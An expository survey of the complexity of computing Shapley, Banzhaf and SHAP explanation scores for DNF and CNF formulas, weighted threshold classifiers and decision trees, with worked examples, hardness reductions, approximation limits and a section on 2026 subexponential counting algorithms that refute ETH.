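Finding a satisfying assignment of a DNF is easy, but counting them all is hard, even if every term has just two variables and no negation. Such a formula can be drawn as a graph with a node for each variable and an edge for each term. The formula is false exactly when the variables set to 1 form an independent set, meaning that no edge joins two of them. For (A AND B) OR (B AND C), the independent sets are the empty set, {A}, {B}, {C}, and {A, C}, so the formula is false on five of the eight inputs and true on three. Provan and Ball proved in 1983 that counting independent sets is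 #P-hard, and Arenas and colleagues cite the same paper for the hardness of counting for DNF formulas.

In the DNF of the example function, each of the two terms is true on two inputs and both are true on one, so the function is true on 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 inputs. With m terms, this correction for overlaps can involve up to 2^m combinations of terms.

All three scores are #P-hard for DNF formulas with at most two unnegated variables per term. For SHAP scores, the number of satisfying assignments can be computed directly from their sum. For the Banzhaf value, adding a fresh variable y as its own term keeps the formula in the class, and the value of y is then the number of independent sets. For the Shapley value in the plain game, an OR-substitution turns X AND Y into ℓ² terms of two variables each, so the class is closed under this substitution and the reduction from counting applies.

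### Clauses that overlap in a chain

Kara and colleagues' example of a closed class, the β-acyclic CNF formulas without negations, is an exception. A CNF is β-acyclic if we can delete all its variables one at a time, each time choosing a variable whose remaining clauses form a chain, with each clause contained in the next. If every clause has two variables, this means the graph with variables as vertices and clauses as edges has no cycles.

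Because of the chain, summing over the deleted variable x takes little computation. Suppose x occurs in k clauses of the chain. If x is 1, all of them are true. If x is 0, the other variables have to make them true, and any setting that makes the smallest clause true also makes the larger ones true. An algorithm therefore has to distinguish only k + 1 cases, one for each possible number of clauses that the other variables leave false, instead of every setting of those variables. It can store the results as weights on the shortened clauses and go on to the next variable.

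The procedure can count the satisfying assignments of (A OR B) AND (B OR C). It first removes A, which occurs in only one clause and has two possible values if B is 1 and one if B is 0. B then occurs in the shortened clause {B} and in {B, C}, which contains it, so B can be removed next. If C is 1, B = 1 contributes 2 assignments and B = 0 contributes 1. If C is 0, B must be 1, which contributes 2. The total is 5. Adding the clause A OR C turns the graph into a triangle. Every variable then occurs in two clauses, neither of which contains the other, so the procedure cannot start.

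### Approximate counts but not approximate scores

DNF formulas have an FPRAS for counting, which Karp, Luby and Madras published in 1989. The algorithm draws a term with probability proportional to the number of inputs on which it is true, then draws one of those inputs. The draw is a hit if no earlier term is true on that input. Every satisfying assignment is a hit for exactly one term, so the expected share of hits is #F divided by the sum of the terms' separate counts. For the example function, that sum is 4 and the expected share is 3/4, so #F is 3. With m terms, the expected share is at least 1/m, so a polynomial number of draws is enough for a small relative error.

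An FPRAS for counting the satisfying assignments of a DNF does not lead to good estimates of the scores, because subtracting counts magnifies their relative errors. If D is a DNF with n variables and #D satisfying assignments, and x is a fresh variable, then the Banzhaf value of x in D OR x is 2^n − #D. This is 1 if D rejects exactly one input and 0 if it rejects none. Telling these cases apart requires estimating #D to a relative error of about 2^(−n), which can take an FPRAS exponential time.

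No other method avoids the problem, at least for DNF formulas with negations. Arenas and colleagues consider the SHAP score of x in D OR x, for an instance with x = 1 and the uniform distribution. The score is 0 if D accepts every input, and positive otherwise. An estimate with a relative error below 100 per cent is 0 exactly when the score is 0, so it would decide whether a DNF accepts every input, which is as hard as deciding whether a CNF is satisfiable. An FPRAS for SHAP scores would therefore imply NP = RP, meaning that randomized algorithms could solve every NP problem in polynomial time, which few researchers believe.

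### The clique argument

Deciding whether a DNF without negations accepts every input is trivial, so the previous proof does not apply to these formulas. Arenas and colleagues extend the result to terms of at most two unnegated variables by using the difficulty of approximating the size of the largest clique in a graph. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to each other, and it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a clique of m nodes from graphs whose cliques all have at most m/3 nodes.

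Given a graph, let G be the DNF that has a variable for each node and a term for each pair of nodes without an edge between them. G outputs 0 exactly when the nodes set to 1 form a clique. Let x be a new variable, and take the classifier G OR x at the instance where all features are 1. Fixing x to 1 makes the output 1, but x would be 1 half the time even if it were left random. The marginal contribution of x to a coalition S is therefore half the probability that G outputs 0 on a random input in which all the features in S are 1. Each clique adds to this probability for every S it contains, so the score of x is a weighted sum over all cliques, with larger weights for larger cliques.

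One way to complete the argument is to replace every node with r copies and join the copies of the same node to each other. A clique of m nodes then becomes a clique of rm copies. All 2^(rm) of its subsets are cliques, and at least half of them have rm/2 or more members. If the original graph instead has no clique of more than m/3 nodes, the new graph has at most 2^n × 2^(rm/3) cliques, none with more than rm/3 members. With r = 3n, the score of x in the first case is at least 2^(2nm−n−1) times the largest possible score in the second. Even a very rough estimate of the score would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

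Reversing signs extends the result to CNF formulas whose clauses have at most two variables, all negated. These are Horn formulas, for which finding a satisfying assignment is easy.

Ranking features is also hard, even though many users only want to know which ones matter most. Arenas and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can decide, for every DNF without negations, whether one feature has a smaller SHAP score than another.

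These results do not rule out estimates with a small absolute error. To estimate a SHAP score, we can draw a random order of the features and a random baseline, and record the feature's marginal contribution, which is −1, 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, averaging about 74,000 draws gives an estimate within 0.01 of the score with 95 per cent probability, regardless of the number of features. This makes it easy to rank two features whose scores differ by 0.1, but scores very close to each other or to zero remain hard cases.

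### Why the plain game can be easier

In the plain game, Shapley values do have an FPRAS for DNF formulas without negations if every term has at most a fixed number w of variables. Suppose x belongs to a term T that contains no other term. If a random order starts with the other variables of T, followed by x, then x changes the output from 0 to 1. This happens with probability 1/(n(n−1)) for a term of two variables, and with probability at least n^(−w) in general. No contribution is negative, so the Shapley value is either 0, when x belongs to no such term, or at least n^(−w). A polynomial number of random orders is therefore enough for a small relative error. The result is useful for formulas that come from a fixed database query, because their terms have bounded length.

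The Banzhaf value has no such lower bound. In G OR y, the Banzhaf value of y is the number of cliques in the graph. The copying argument shows that this number is as hard to approximate as before. So unless NP = RP, Banzhaf values in the plain game have no FPRAS, even with two variables per term.

The difference comes from the coalition sizes that each score weights most heavily. For example, let D be true if both variables in at least one of 50 disjoint pairs are 1, and let x be a separate variable. In the plain game for D OR x, the Shapley value of x is about 0.12, because x often joins before any pair is complete. Its normalized Banzhaf value is (3/4)^50, or about 6 in 10 million, because a medium-sized coalition almost always contains a complete pair. Its SHAP score for the all-ones instance under the uniform distribution is about 8 in a billion, because unknown features are 1 half the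 time and even the empty coalition has a value of nearly 1. Sampling ten thousand random orders gives a good estimate of the Shapley value but will almost certainly give 0 for the SHAP score.

The limit on term length is necessary. In G OR (x AND t1 AND … AND tL), x can change the output only after t1, …, tL have all joined the coalition. If L is large, most of the other variables have usually joined by then too, so the largest cliques again dominate the value of x, and approximating it is hard.

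### Counting in subexponential time

A problem can be #P-hard and still have an algorithm much faster than trying all 2^n inputs. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed a limit on this speed-up, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a CNF with at most three variables per clause is satisfiable. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Counting satisfying assignments is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, so ETH implies the same kind of lower bound for counting.

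In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently. Both found algorithms that count satisfying assignments in 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) is a quantity that eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Lance Fortnow's post in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's bound for every fixed k as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

times a polynomial in the number of variables and clauses. According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, although OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound.

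*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods using the formula (A OR B) AND (B OR C), counted above. If the clauses shared no variable, we could count the satisfying inputs for each one separately and multiply the counts, but both contain B. The method therefore introduces a number T. It writes each clause as a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, then replaces B in the second polynomial with (1 − T) × B + T × C. Summing the product of the two polynomials over all eight inputs gives 5 − 2T.

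At T = 0 the formula is unchanged, and the sum is the count, 5. At T = 1 the second clause becomes C OR C, so the formula splits into two parts, one with three satisfying assignments and the other with one, and the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope at T = 1 is −2, so extending the line back to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5. As with the OR-substitution, we get the count by reconstructing a polynomial from its values at other points.

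In a large formula, no value of T separates the variables completely. OpenAI's method therefore also uses a few summaries of each group of variables, such as how many of its variables are 1, and goes through all combinations of summary values. It reconstructs the polynomial from its values and derivatives at several points. Smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer points requires more derivatives, which take a lot of computation. The main part of the proof shows how to keep all this computation below 2^(cn) for every c > 0.

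OpenAI's second method and Anthropic's algorithm work on a network of tables instead. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes Anthropic's version. Tables that share information must agree on it, and the algorithm rewrites the tests for agreement as a sum of positive and negative terms, each quick to evaluate. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the procedure on the smaller network.

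### From faster counts to faster scores

The new bound also applies to computing the Banzhaf value of x in a k-CNF F, because this value equals #F[x:=1] − #F[x:=0] and both restricted formulas are k-CNFs with n − 1 variables. For a DNF with at most k variables per term, we can compute the value for the negated formula, which is a k-CNF, and reverse the sign.

The Shapley value also needs counts by size, but the OR-substitution does not help here because it multiplies the number of variables by up to n + 1 and produces clauses of unbounded length. Even a much smaller increase in variables would be too much. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes, for a different group of problems, that an encoding with about n log n variables loses the subexponential bound.

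Weights can replace the copies. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) shows that the new algorithms can also sum products of integer weights, where each weight depends on at most k variables. If each variable contributes a factor of z when it is 1 and a factor of 1 when it is 0, the weighted count of F is Σ_j z^j × #_j F, where j is the number of ones. If z is larger than any possible count, the counts by size are again the digits of the result, now in base z.

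Goenka and Jhanwar prove a running time that is subexponential in the total number of variables and constraints. If the number of clauses is at most proportional to n, this gives Shapley values in 2^(O(n/√log n)) steps, up to polynomial factors. SHAP scores can be computed the same way, using the features' probabilities, scaled up to whole numbers, as weights.

To count satisfying assignments of formulas with many more clauses, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use sparsification, which writes a k-CNF as an OR of formulas with fewer clauses. These formulas have the same variables and no satisfying assignment in common, so their counts add up to the count of the original. Their counts by size must then add up too, which suggests that Shapley values take subexponential time for every k-CNF. Goenka and Jhanwar could not use sparsification to verify counts,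 because their weights depend on how the formula is written and not just on which inputs satisfy it. Neither paper discusses Shapley values, so whether the bound extends to them for all k-CNFs remains unproven.

### What the new algorithms leave in place

Computing the scores remains #P-hard. The new bound is smaller than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough, but larger than any polynomial. Its advantage over 2^n grows very slowly. With natural logarithms, log log n / √log n is about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.36 for 10^100. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant hidden in the O were 3, the bound would improve on trying all inputs only for n above roughly 10^126.

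Several researchers have worked out the sizes from the details of the proofs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider determined when OpenAI's two algorithms stop being an exhaustive search. Dias and Lima compared the bound with 2^n steps, and Majdoddin compared it with the best earlier algorithms.

| Calculation | Algorithm and formulas | Size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Szeider | OpenAI, interpolation | 2^(10^10) variables |
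| Szeider | OpenAI, network of tables | 2^131071 variables and clauses |
| Dias and Lima | OpenAI, network of tables, random 3-CNF near the satisfiability threshold | 2^(5×10^11) variables |
| Majdoddin | Anthropic, 3-CNF with as many clauses as variables | 2^33858 clauses, or about 2^420 after improvements |
| Majdoddin | Anthropic, any 3-CNF | 2^(2.2×10^12) variables, or an estimated 2^(8.6×10^9) after improvements |

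The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store a formula of any of these sizes. Better constants alone will not make the sizes practical. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's gives a speedup on general 3-CNF formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The proof uses a model that counts only the main term of the running time.

The refutation removes the basis for earlier lower bounds that assumed ETH. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can decide in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps whether a CNF of length L is satisfiable, for any fixed ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to Weak ETH, under which no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, again for any fixed ε > 0. The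 new algorithms are consistent with the hypothesis, because n log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε.

Under the counting version of the hypothesis, no algorithm can count the satisfying assignments of a CNF with n variables, m clauses and two variables per clause in 2^((n+m)^(1−ε)) steps. The same limit applies to computing SHAP scores and Banzhaf values for these formulas, because the reductions from counting leave the formula unchanged or add a single variable.

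When clauses can have any length, even a much weaker speed-up remains unproved. Brunner and colleagues note that nobody has refuted the hypothesis that deciding satisfiability for such formulas takes about 2^n steps, up to a polynomial factor in the number of clauses. An algorithm that computed Banzhaf values or SHAP scores for every CNF in 1.99^n steps, up to the same kind of factor, would refute it.

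## Linear threshold classifiers

A linear threshold classifier gives each feature a weight and outputs 1 if the weights of the features that equal 1 add up to at least a quota, q. This rule is called a perceptron in machine learning and a weighted voting game in voting theory, where an example is a shareholder vote with one vote per share. A lender might use such a rule by giving an applicant 2 points for a steady job, 1 for a guarantor and 1 for a record without defaults, and accepting anyone with at least 3 points.

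In the plain game, the job changes the decision when it is added to the guarantor, the clean record or both. Its Banzhaf value is therefore 3, and its Shapley value is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. The guarantor and the clean record each change the decision only when added to the job alone, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/6. The job is worth twice as many points as the guarantor but has three times its Banzhaf value and four times its Shapley value.

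This classifier is the example function F with one feature recoded. If X3 = 1 stands for a past default, the rule becomes 2·X1 + X2 − X3 ≥ 2, which is X1 AND (X2 OR NOT X3). The Banzhaf values of F were 3, 1 and −1, so recoding a feature reverses the sign of its own Banzhaf value and leaves the others unchanged. The Shapley values of F were 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6, so recoding X3 also changes the Shapley values of X1 and X2, because it alters the sizes of the coalitions.

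### Weights and scores

When a classifier has many features of moderate weight, their Shapley values are often nearly proportional to those weights. Matsui and Matsui (2000), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, give the values for the US Electoral College of the 1990s, treating each state as one player. The largest state had 54 of the 538 votes, or 10.0 per cent, and a Shapley value of 0.108. The smallest had 3 votes, or 0.56 per cent, and a value of 0.0054.

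Under other rules, scores can be far from proportional to weights. Matsui and Matsui describe a family of games in which one player has weight 1, the other n − 1 have weight 10, and the quota is 5n − 4. With five players the quota is 21, any three players reach it, and all five have equal scores. With six players the quota is 26, which takes three of the heavy players, so the light player never changes the outcome and its score is zero. A feature's score depends on how many subsets of the other features fall short of the quota by no more than that feature's weight, so an exact algorithm has to count those subsets.

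### A table of partial sums

A feature i with a positive weight w_i changes the output when it joins a coalition whose weight is at least q − w_i but less than q. To compute its scores, we need the number of such coalitions, and for the Shapley value we also need their sizes. Let c(s, k) be the number of coalitions with total weight s and k members. We start with c(0, 0) = 1 and all other entries 0, then bring in the features one at a time:

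c(s, k) ← c(s, k) + c(s − w_i, k − 1)

The first term counts the coalitions without feature i and the second those with it. Going through s from high to low ensures that no coalition includes the same feature twice. The procedure multiplies out the product of the factors (1 + y·z^(w_i)), where the power of z records the weight and the power of y the size. For the lender's rule, the product is

(1 + yz²)(1 + yz)(1 + yz) = 1 + 2yz + yz² + y²z² + 2y²z³ + y³z⁴

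The term 2y²z³, for example, stands for two coalitions with two members and weight 3.

To score feature i, we need the table for the other features only. There is no need to build it from scratch, because Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, removes a player by running the update backwards. Let c_i(s, k) count the coalitions without i. Every coalition with i consists of i and a coalition that is lighter by w_i and smaller by one, so

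c_i(s, k) = c(s, k) − c_i(s − w_i, k − 1)

We now compute the entries in order of increasing s, so the entry on the right is always known. This is equivalent to dividing the product polynomial by 1 + y·z^(w_i).

| Weight | Members | All features | Without the job | Without the guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
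| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scores follow from the reduced tables:

Shapley(i) = Σ_k k!(n−k−1)!/n! × Σ_s c_i(s, k), with s running from q − w_i to q − 1

The Banzhaf value is the same sum without the coefficients. For the job, s is 1 or 2, and the table without the job has two coalitions with one member and one with two members in these rows, so the job's Shapley value is 2 × 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. For the guarantor, s is 2, and the only coalition has one member, so the Shapley value is 1/6. One formula in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) starts the sum at q − w_i − 1, which would double the guarantor's value to 1/3, but the paper's algorithm uses the correct lower limit.

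Negative weights require a table that extends below zero. A feature with a negative weight lowers the output from 1 to 0 when it joins a coalition whose weight is at least q but less than q − w_i. In F, the weight of X3 is −1 and the quota is 2, so X3 changes the output only when it joins a coalition of weight exactly 2. The only such coalition is {X1}, so the Shapley value of X3 is −1/6, as before.

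For the SHAP score under a product distribution, we replace the factor for feature j by

1 − p_j + p_j·z^(w_j) + y·z^(w_j·e_j)

where p_j is the probability that the feature equals 1 and e_j is its value in the instance. The first two terms cover the case where the value is unknown, and the last the case where it is known. If e_i = 1, the SHAP score of i is 1 − p_i times the Shapley formula above, applied to the new table. For an applicant with all three advantages and the uniform distribution, the scores are 11/24 for the job and 1/12 each for the guarantor and the clean record. They add up to 5/8, as the scores of F did.

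### Running time

With positive weights, the table needs about n × q entries, because sums of q or more are not needed. Adding or removing a feature takes one step per entry. Computing all n Shapley values therefore takes O(n²q) steps, and computing all n Banzhaf values takes O(nq) because their table does not record sizes. *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games* (Uno, 2003) achieved these bounds, improving on earlier algorithms by a factor of n. Kakimura and Terai multiply the polynomials with the fast Fourier transform and need only O(n + q log q) steps for the Banzhaf values and O(nq log q) for the Shapley values. All these bounds count adding two n-bit numbers as one step.

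Kurz applied the method to the International Monetary Fund, whose 188 member countries can form 2^188, or about 4 × 10^56, coalitions. Using the 2016 voting weights and a quota of 85 per cent, Kurz computed all Banzhaf values in under 3 seconds and all Shapley values in under 7 minutes on an ordinary computer. To avoid slow arithmetic with very large numbers, Kurz computed each count modulo each of three primes close to 2^63 and reconstructed the count from the remainders.

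At this quota, the United States and Japan have almost the same Banzhaf value, although the United States has far more votes. A member's Banzhaf value is the number of winning coalitions with it minus the number without it. The United States holds more than 15 per cent of the votes, so it belongs to every winning coalition, and Japan belongs to nearly all of them. The two countries' Shapley values differ clearly. Sampling random coalitions would be a poor substitute for the exact method, because only about one coalition in 87,000 wins.

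### Why large weights make the problem hard

This algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it takes polynomial time in the numerical values of the weights but can take exponential time in the length of the input, which contains only their digits. For example, a 50-digit weight fits on one line, but a table that covers sums of this size has about 10^50 columns.

For arbitrary weights, computing the scores is #P-hard. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, proved this for the Shapley value by a reduction from counting subset sums. Given whole numbers with total M, the task is to count the subsets that add up to M/2. The reduction makes each number a player's weight, adds another player of weight 1, and sets the quota to M/2 + 1. The extra player is decisive for a coalition exactly when the coalition's weight is M/2, so its Banzhaf value is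 the number of solutions.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, with M = 10, the solutions are {1, 4} and {2, 3}. In the game with weights 1, 2, 3, 4, 1 and quota 6, the last player has a Banzhaf value of 2 and a Shapley value of 2 × 2!2!/5! = 1/15.

The Shapley value determines the count only because both solutions have two members and therefore the same coefficient. Deng and Papadimitriou ensure this by starting from instances in which all solutions have the same size. One way to obtain such instances is to add a partner for each number and increase both by large amounts, chosen so that every solution contains exactly one number from each pair.

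The reduction by OR-substitution does not help here because it can turn a threshold rule into a function that is not a threshold rule. For example, it can turn "X AND Y", which is a threshold rule, into "(X1 OR X2) AND (Y1 OR Y2)", which is not. If the second function were a threshold rule, {X1, Y1} and {X2, Y2} would both have to reach the quota, while {X1, X2} and {Y1, Y2} would both have to miss it. This is impossible because the two pairs of sets have the same total weight.

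Prasad and Kelly proved in 1990 that computing the Banzhaf value is #P-complete. In *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) showed that the Banzhaf value of a suitable game can equal any count in #P. The number of orders in which a player is decisive, which determines the Shapley value, cannot equal most numbers because it is a sum of terms k!(n−k−1)!, each a multiple of ⌈(n−1)/2⌉!. The count therefore has to be extracted from it by a further calculation. They also proved that deciding in which of two games a player has the higher value is as hard as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

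Even deciding whether a feature matters at all is NP-complete. Matsui and Matsui show this with the same construction, in which the extra player's score is positive exactly if some subset adds up to M/2. So neither score has an FPRAS unless NP = RP. As with DNF formulas, the number of satisfying assignments is easier to approximate, and Morris and Sinclair found an FPRAS for it in 1999.

### When the weights are manageable

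The hardness proof relies on exponentially large weights, and few trained classifiers need that much precision. For a classifier with 30 features and weights between −10 and 10, rounding the weights to two decimals and multiplying by 100 gives whole numbers and a table with fewer than a million entries. The scores are then exact for the rounded classifier. Rounding can shift a total by up to 30 × 0.005 = 0.15, so inputs whose total is within 0.15 of the quota may change class.

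Large weights don't slow the computation much if there are only a few different ones, because a coalition's weight then depends only on how many members it has of each weight. Aziz and Paterson (2008), in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*, use this to compute Banzhaf values in O(k(n/k)^k) steps for n features with k different weights. For example, if 30 features have three different weights, with ten features of each, there are 11³ = 1,331 combinations of counts to consider instead of about a billion coalitions. If all weights differ and are large, an algorithm by Klinz and Woeginger splits the features into two halves, lists the total weight of every subset of each half, and combines the two lists. This takes about 2^(n/2) steps. With 40 features, each list has about a million entries.

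Recent work applies the same methods to players other than features. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, score the training examples of a classifier that takes a weighted vote among the k examples closest to the input. They prove that computing the Banzhaf values is #P-hard by a reduction from weighted voting games, and compute them with a table in O(Wkn²) steps, where W is the largest possible sum of k weights. With equal weights, the time falls to O(nk²). Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, treat whole classifiers as players with one vote each. For two classes, they give closed formulas for both values, even though ties count as half a correct answer.

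### A score for the sum or for the decision

A linear regression outputs the weighted sum itself, b + Σ w_j·x_j, and its SHAP scores are trivial. When a feature's value becomes known, its expected contribution w_i·p_i changes to w_i·e_i, regardless of what else is known. Every marginal contribution is the same, so its average is

SHAP(i) = w_i × (e_i − p_i)

For the successful applicant, the scores for the points total are 1 for the job and 1/2 each for the guarantor and the clean record, in proportion to their points. The scores for the decision are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, so the job's score is 5.5 times each of the others. They are not in proportion to the points because the quota makes the effect of one feature on the decision depend on the other features.

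A logistic regression replaces the sharp quota with the smooth curve σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and outputs a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing its SHAP scores is #P-hard even for the uniform distribution, by a reduction from counting the ways to split a set of numbers into two halves with equal sums. Smoothing does not help because the exact number of inputs that reach the quota can still be recovered from the average output. With whole-number weights, the total always differs from q − 1/2 by at least 1/2. Multiplying this difference by 4n before applying σ therefore gives an output within e^(−2n) of 0 or 1. The average output times 2^n is then within 0.3 of the count, so rounding gives it exactly. By efficiency, the average can be computed from the SHAP scores.

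The problem is no longer hard if we explain the log-odds, the value before σ is applied, because this is a linear function. Many users of logistic regression can accept this, but the scores then add up to a difference in log-odds rather than probability. If the weights are small whole numbers, the table also gives the probability of each total, so we can compute the average of σ.

The same split occurs in generalized additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature, β_0 + Σ β_j·f_j(x_j). Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, compare models that output this sum with models that output 1 if the sum is at least zero. If each feature has a small fixed set of values, computing SHAP scores takes polynomial time for the sum but is #P-complete for the class. With yes/no features, this holds whether the f_j are simple curves or neural networks, because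 each f_j has only two values and the classifier is an ordinary threshold rule. But if a feature has a very large or continuous range and f_j is a neural network or a set of boosted trees, even the average of f_j can be hard to compute, which makes computing the scores of the sum #P-hard too.

Bassan and colleagues found this gap between explaining the sum and explaining the class only for SHAP scores. For an additive classifier on yes/no features, it is easy to find a smallest set of feature values that forces the decision. The method fixes features one at a time, starting with those whose change could lower the total most, until the rest can no longer reverse the decision. The successful applicant has 4 points, one more than necessary, so the job and the guarantor are enough to force the decision.

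### Corrections to the list of easy classifiers

Van den Broeck and colleagues listed random forests and other additive tree ensembles among the models whose SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) corrected this in *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores*, pointing out that the argument covers only ensembles that output a sum or an average. Most random forests used for classification decide by vote instead, and computing their SHAP scores is #P-hard.

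The proof turns a CNF with t clauses into a forest with one tree per clause and t − 1 trees that always vote 0, so the majority votes 1 exactly when all clauses are true. For F, the forest has two clause trees and one tree that always votes 0. Under the uniform distribution, the average share of votes for 1 is (1/2 + 3/4 + 0)/3 = 5/12, but the forest outputs 1 with probability 3/8. An algorithm that averages the trees' scores therefore explains the share of votes rather than the forest's decision. The hardness result extends to weighted votes and boosted trees and contradicts similar claims in several other papers, including work by Lundberg and colleagues.

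Huang and Marques-Silva also extended the list of easy cases to deterministic and decomposable circuits with more than two classes. Earlier algorithms for these circuits required two classes. They make one copy of the classifier for each class, which outputs 1 for that class and 0 otherwise, then multiply each copy's scores by the class number and add them up. The resulting scores depend on how the classes are numbered. In one of their examples, a tree outputs class 1 if the first feature is 1, class 2 if only the second is, and class 0 otherwise. For the input (1,1), the first feature has a score of −1/4. If classes 1 and 2 swap numbers, its score becomes 5/8.

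## Decision trees and tree ensembles

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A tree for the example function F = X1 AND (X2 OR NOT X3) tests X1 first and outputs 0 if X1 is 0. If X1 is 1, it tests X2 and outputs 1 if X2 is 1. If X2 is 0, it tests X3 and outputs 1 only if X3 is 0.

Each leaf corresponds to a term, the AND of all the answers on the path from the root to that leaf. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so no two of these terms are ever true together, which makes trees a special case of deterministic and decomposable circuits. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, therefore write a tree as a sum over its paths. For a Boolean classifier, only the leaves labelled 1 contribute to the sum:

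F = X1·X2 + X1·(1 − X2)·(1 − X3)

The terms of the DNF (X1 AND X2) OR (X1 AND NOT X3) overlap, so the function it represents is not their sum. Any DNF can be rewritten as a decision tree, but the tree can be exponentially larger than the formula.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are linear, meaning that adding games adds their values and multiplying a game by a number multiplies its values by the same number. We can therefore compute the values for each leaf separately and add them up.

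### The values for a single term

Take a term with a unnegated and b negated variables, and let the variables join in a random order, as in the plain game. The term is true once all the unnegated variables have joined, provided that none of the negated ones has. An unnegated variable makes it true exactly when it joins after the other a − 1 unnegated variables and before all b negated ones. This happens in (a−1)!·b! of the (a+b)! possible orders of the term's variables. A negated variable makes the term false exactly when it joins after all a unnegated variables and before the other b − 1 negated ones. The Shapley values are therefore

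(a−1)!·b!/(a+b)! for an unnegated variable

−a!·(b−1)!/(a+b)! for a negated variable

Variables outside the term have the value 0. They don't affect the formula, because inserting them between the term's variables leaves the term's variables in random order.

For the normalized Banzhaf value, adding a variable to a coalition changes the term's truth value only if the coalition contains all the other unnegated variables and none of the other negated ones. A uniformly random coalition meets this condition for each of these a + b − 1 variables independently with probability 1/2, so the Banzhaf value is 1/2^(a+b−1) for an unnegated variable and −1/2^(a+b−1) for a negated one.

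The two leaves of F give the following values.

| Term | Shapley: X1 | X2 | X3 | Banzhaf: X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 AND X2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X1 AND NOT X2 AND NOT X3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Sum | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

The sums match the values computed earlier. The Shapley values in the second row add up to 0, as efficiency requires, because that term is false on both the all-ones and the all-zeros input. For a tree with L leaves and depth D, computing all the values takes about L × D steps.

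Ieong and Shoham derived the Shapley formula in 2005, in *Marginal Contribution Nets*, for games written as a list of rules, each of which assigns a number to a pattern of present and absent players. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* presents the formula as new, adds the Banzhaf version, and shows that both also hold for ORs. An OR equals 1 minus the AND of its negated parts. Negating the parts swaps the roles of a and b, and the minus sign swaps them back, so X2 OR NOT X3 has the same Shapley values as X2 AND NOT X3: 1/2 for X2 and −1/2 for X3.

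### Scores against a baseline

The same formula works for a baseline game. For each test on the path to a leaf, we check separately whether the instance and the baseline take the branch towards that leaf.

- If only the instance passes, the feature has to be in the coalition, so it enters the term unnegated.
- If only the baseline passes, the feature has to be absent, so it enters the term negated.
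- If both pass, the feature makes no difference and we leave it out.
- If neither passes, no coalition can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing.

For F with the instance (1,1,1) and the baseline (0,0,1), only the instance passes the two tests for the leaf X1 AND X2, so X1 and X2 get 1/2 each. The other leaf requires X3 = 0, which neither input satisfies, so it adds nothing, and the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, as before.

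The features do not have to be Boolean. In an example from *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, a leaf has the output 4, and an input reaches it if age is below 55, blood sugar is at least 75 and cholesterol is below 210. The instance has the values 35, 60 and 200, and the baseline has 60, 80 and 180. Only the instance passes the age test, only the baseline passes the sugar test, and both pass the cholesterol test. The leaf's term is therefore 4 × (age AND NOT sugar), which gives age a score of 2, sugar −2 and cholesterol 0. If a path tests a feature several times, an input passes for that feature only if it passes all of those tests.

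### TreeSHAP

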